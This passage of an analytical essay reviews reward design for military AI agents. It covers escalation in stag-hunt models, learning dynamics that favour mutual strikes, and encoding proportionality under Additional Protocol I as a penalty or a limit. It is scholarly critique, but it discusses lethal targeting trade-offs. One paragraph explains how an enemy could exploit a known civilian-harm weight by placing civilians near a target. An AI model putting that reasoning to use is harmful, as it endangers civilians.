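*Adversary decision-making using Markov models* (Andreas, Dorismond and Gamarra, 2023) uses the last of these rewards to study how the US Air Force might discourage an adversary from striking first. Its agent tries to minimise the adversary's maximum obtainable reward. This can make an attack less attractive, but the agent would also avoid anything that made peace more attractive. Suppose a concession by A would raise B's payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 5. B would then hold back if it thought the probability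 of A doing the same was above one-half, rather than two-thirds. An agent whose reward was the negative of B's payoff would be penalised for the concession.

### Why learning can lead to the worse equilibrium

Separate payoffs for the two sides make restraint possible, but learning agents may still not choose it. Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens when two independent learners play the stag hunt indefinitely. At each step, one learner reconsiders its action and chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the payoff is what that option would earn against the other's current action. The higher β is, the less often the learner chooses the option with the lower payoff.

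| β | Time spent in mutual restraint | Time spent in mutual strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

At β = 10, the probability of finding the learners at the worse equilibrium is 0.99995. A learner that strikes by mistake during mutual restraint loses 1, because it gets 3 instead of 4. A learner that holds back by mistake during mutual strikes loses 2, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The larger loss makes the second mistake about 22,000 times rarer than the first, so the learners are far more likely to leave mutual restraint than to return to it. Game theorists call the equilibrium that is more robust to such mistakes risk-dominant.

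The figure of 0.99995 is a share of time in the very long run, so it does not mean that peace would soon collapse. Learners that started in mutual restraint would stay there for about 44,000 steps on average, but once they switched to mutual strikes, they would need about a billion steps to return. Garrido-Merchán says that more data or a larger network would not remove this bias, because it comes from the payoffs and the way the agents learn.

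Changing the payoffs can remove it. Suppose a side that is attacked while holding back gets 2.5 instead of 1, because it has hidden or dispersed its forces. A side that holds back by mistake now loses only 0.5, and by the same calculation both learners hold back 99.3% of the time. Andreas and colleagues studied an Air Force concept that is meant to make forces harder to target by operating aircraft from a changing set of bases.

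*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that learning agents' attitude to risk can also determine which equilibrium they reach. But if one equilibrium is both better for everyone and safer, they reach it whatever their attitude to risk.

Another option is to reward each agent for the other's success. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) finds that such agents do better in games of this kind. If both sides in the example maximised the sum of the two payoffs, striking by mistake would lower that sum by 4 and holding back by mistake would lower it by only 2, so restraint would become the more robust equilibrium. But this changes the game, and a state cannot choose its enemy's reward.

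### What the enemy wants, and who else is involved

A state usually doesn't know its enemy's payoffs. Andreas and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming their model contains every reward the adversary expects. In the crisis above, suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is an aggressor who will strike in any case. The probability that B holds back is then at most 60%, so A should strike. If B is not an aggressor but knows about A's suspicion, it should strike too. Two states that both prefer peace can go to war because each doubts the other. Watching B hold back for a while may not reassure A much, since an aggressor waiting for a better moment would do the same.

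Third parties can change what an outcome is worth. McCarthy and colleagues mention that American and British setbacks in the Second World War led to Soviet forces reaching Berlin first. In a two-player model, Berlin would count as an Allied gain whichever ally captured it, although the difference mattered a great deal to all three governments.

When a game has several equilibria, it is also unclear what a developer should train an agent to find. Garrido-Merchán argues that Nash equilibrium is a poor target in general-sum games because there may be many equilibria, some worse for everyone, and the concept does not explain how the players would settle on one. One alternative is to train the agent to find a best response to a stated range of opponents. Another is to commit to a policy first, if the other side will believe the commitment. A learning agent's credibility depends partly on who can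 retrain it, since a promise to hold back is not very credible if the agent's owners can replace its policy overnight.

### Proportionality as a price or a limit

Civilians suffer much of the harm of war but are not players in any of these games. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the duties that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places on attackers. They must distinguish military objectives from civilians. They must also keep attacks proportionate, and Article 51(5)(b) prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires them to take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

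One way to encode proportionality is as a penalty. If an attack has military advantage a and expected civilian harm h, the reward could be a − λh, where λ is the price of a unit of harm. Another is a constrained MDP, which keeps harm out of the reward and limits its total:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ aₜ ], subject to E[ Σ γᵗ hₜ ] ≤ d

Both the limit and the penalty have problems. A limit on total harm would allow one grossly excessive attack if the others harmed nobody. A separate limit for each attack would prevent this, but it would be the same for a minor target as for a decisive one. A limit also gives the agent no reason to take further precautions once it meets the limit. Suppose an attack by day has an advantage of 10 and an expected harm of 2, while the same attack by night has an advantage of 9.5 and an expected harm of 0.5. With a limit of 2, the agent attacks by day. With a penalty, it waits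 for night only if λ is above one-third, and the Protocol does not give a value for λ.

Maathuis (2026), in *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, tried to teach an agent to judge proportionality. The agent had to label 54 combinations of injuries, deaths, damage to objects and military advantage, each graded in categories such as low, medium and high, as proportionate or disproportionate. It received +10 for agreeing with an expert rule and −10 for disagreeing. It learned to classify all 54 correctly, but the expert rule already contained every answer, so the result shows that Q-learning can memorise a table. People had already made the difficult judgements when they decided what counted as high advantage and which combinations were excessive. When Maathuis included psychological harm, the number of disproportionate cases rose from 20 to 22. The agent learned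 the new table just as well, but it had no way to determine which table was right.

Critics object that nobody can set these weights in advance. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) argues that proportionality depends on the situation and will usually require some human control. The military value of a bridge may depend on whether troops are about to cross it. A fixed weight also helps an enemy who learns it. If λ is 0.5, an ammunition depot worth 10 is safe from attack once the expected harm exceeds 20, so an unscrupulous enemy can work out how many civilians to keep nearby to protect it.

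*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) describes a dilemma in which a machine provably cannot identify the better option, because it would first have to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. This is a weak reason to prefer human judgement, since people have no general method for solving the halting problem either.

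A stronger objection is that the rules on targeting bind human decision-makers, so a machine can neither obey nor break them (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025). *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. A penalty or limit might help a commander comply with the law, but the commander would still have to judge whether the attack was lawful.

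People who want to encode the rules can accept this and still see a benefit. Commanders already weigh civilian harm against military advantage, often under time pressure, and lawyers can examine a written rule before anyone uses it. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) reports the view that machines cannot yet act proportionately, but adds that future systems might do so very well. With a cautious limit, an agent could automatically reject some attacks and refer the rest to a person, which would be much easier than deciding what is excessive.

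### Can a better reward solve the problem?

Many of the faults described here have specific remedies. Dropping the distance bonus made aircraft better at escaping, and repayments would remove the incentive to cross into an ambush. Developers can give each side its own payoffs, include the harm from escalation, and represent doubts about the enemy's aims as beliefs about several types of opponent. A better reward can matter more than a better algorithm. In *CoupVisor*, Huynh (2026) trained the same network on the same data from a card game with two different rewards. The network did much worse than simple imitation with a reward for short-term gains, but outperformed every other method with one based on winning.

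The opposing argument is that the aims of a war cannot be settled before it is fought. The value of a city may depend on what the enemy would concede to get it back, whether another state is about to intervene, and how many people have already died for it. Governments expand or reduce their aims as they learn these things, whereas an agent needs a ranking of outcomes before it can train. Developers could make the current aim part of the state and train the agent on many possible aims. But they would have to list those aims in advance, and the agent would not be trained for any they had not thought of.

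The designers of TigerClaw wrote that a reward should ideally lead to behaviour that a military expert would find reasonable. For a short engagement with a fixed purpose, such as stopping a missile heading for a ship, experts can probably agree on what is reasonable, and testing can bring the reward close to that standard. They are much less likely to agree on when to start, widen or end a war, because that depends on what the war is for.
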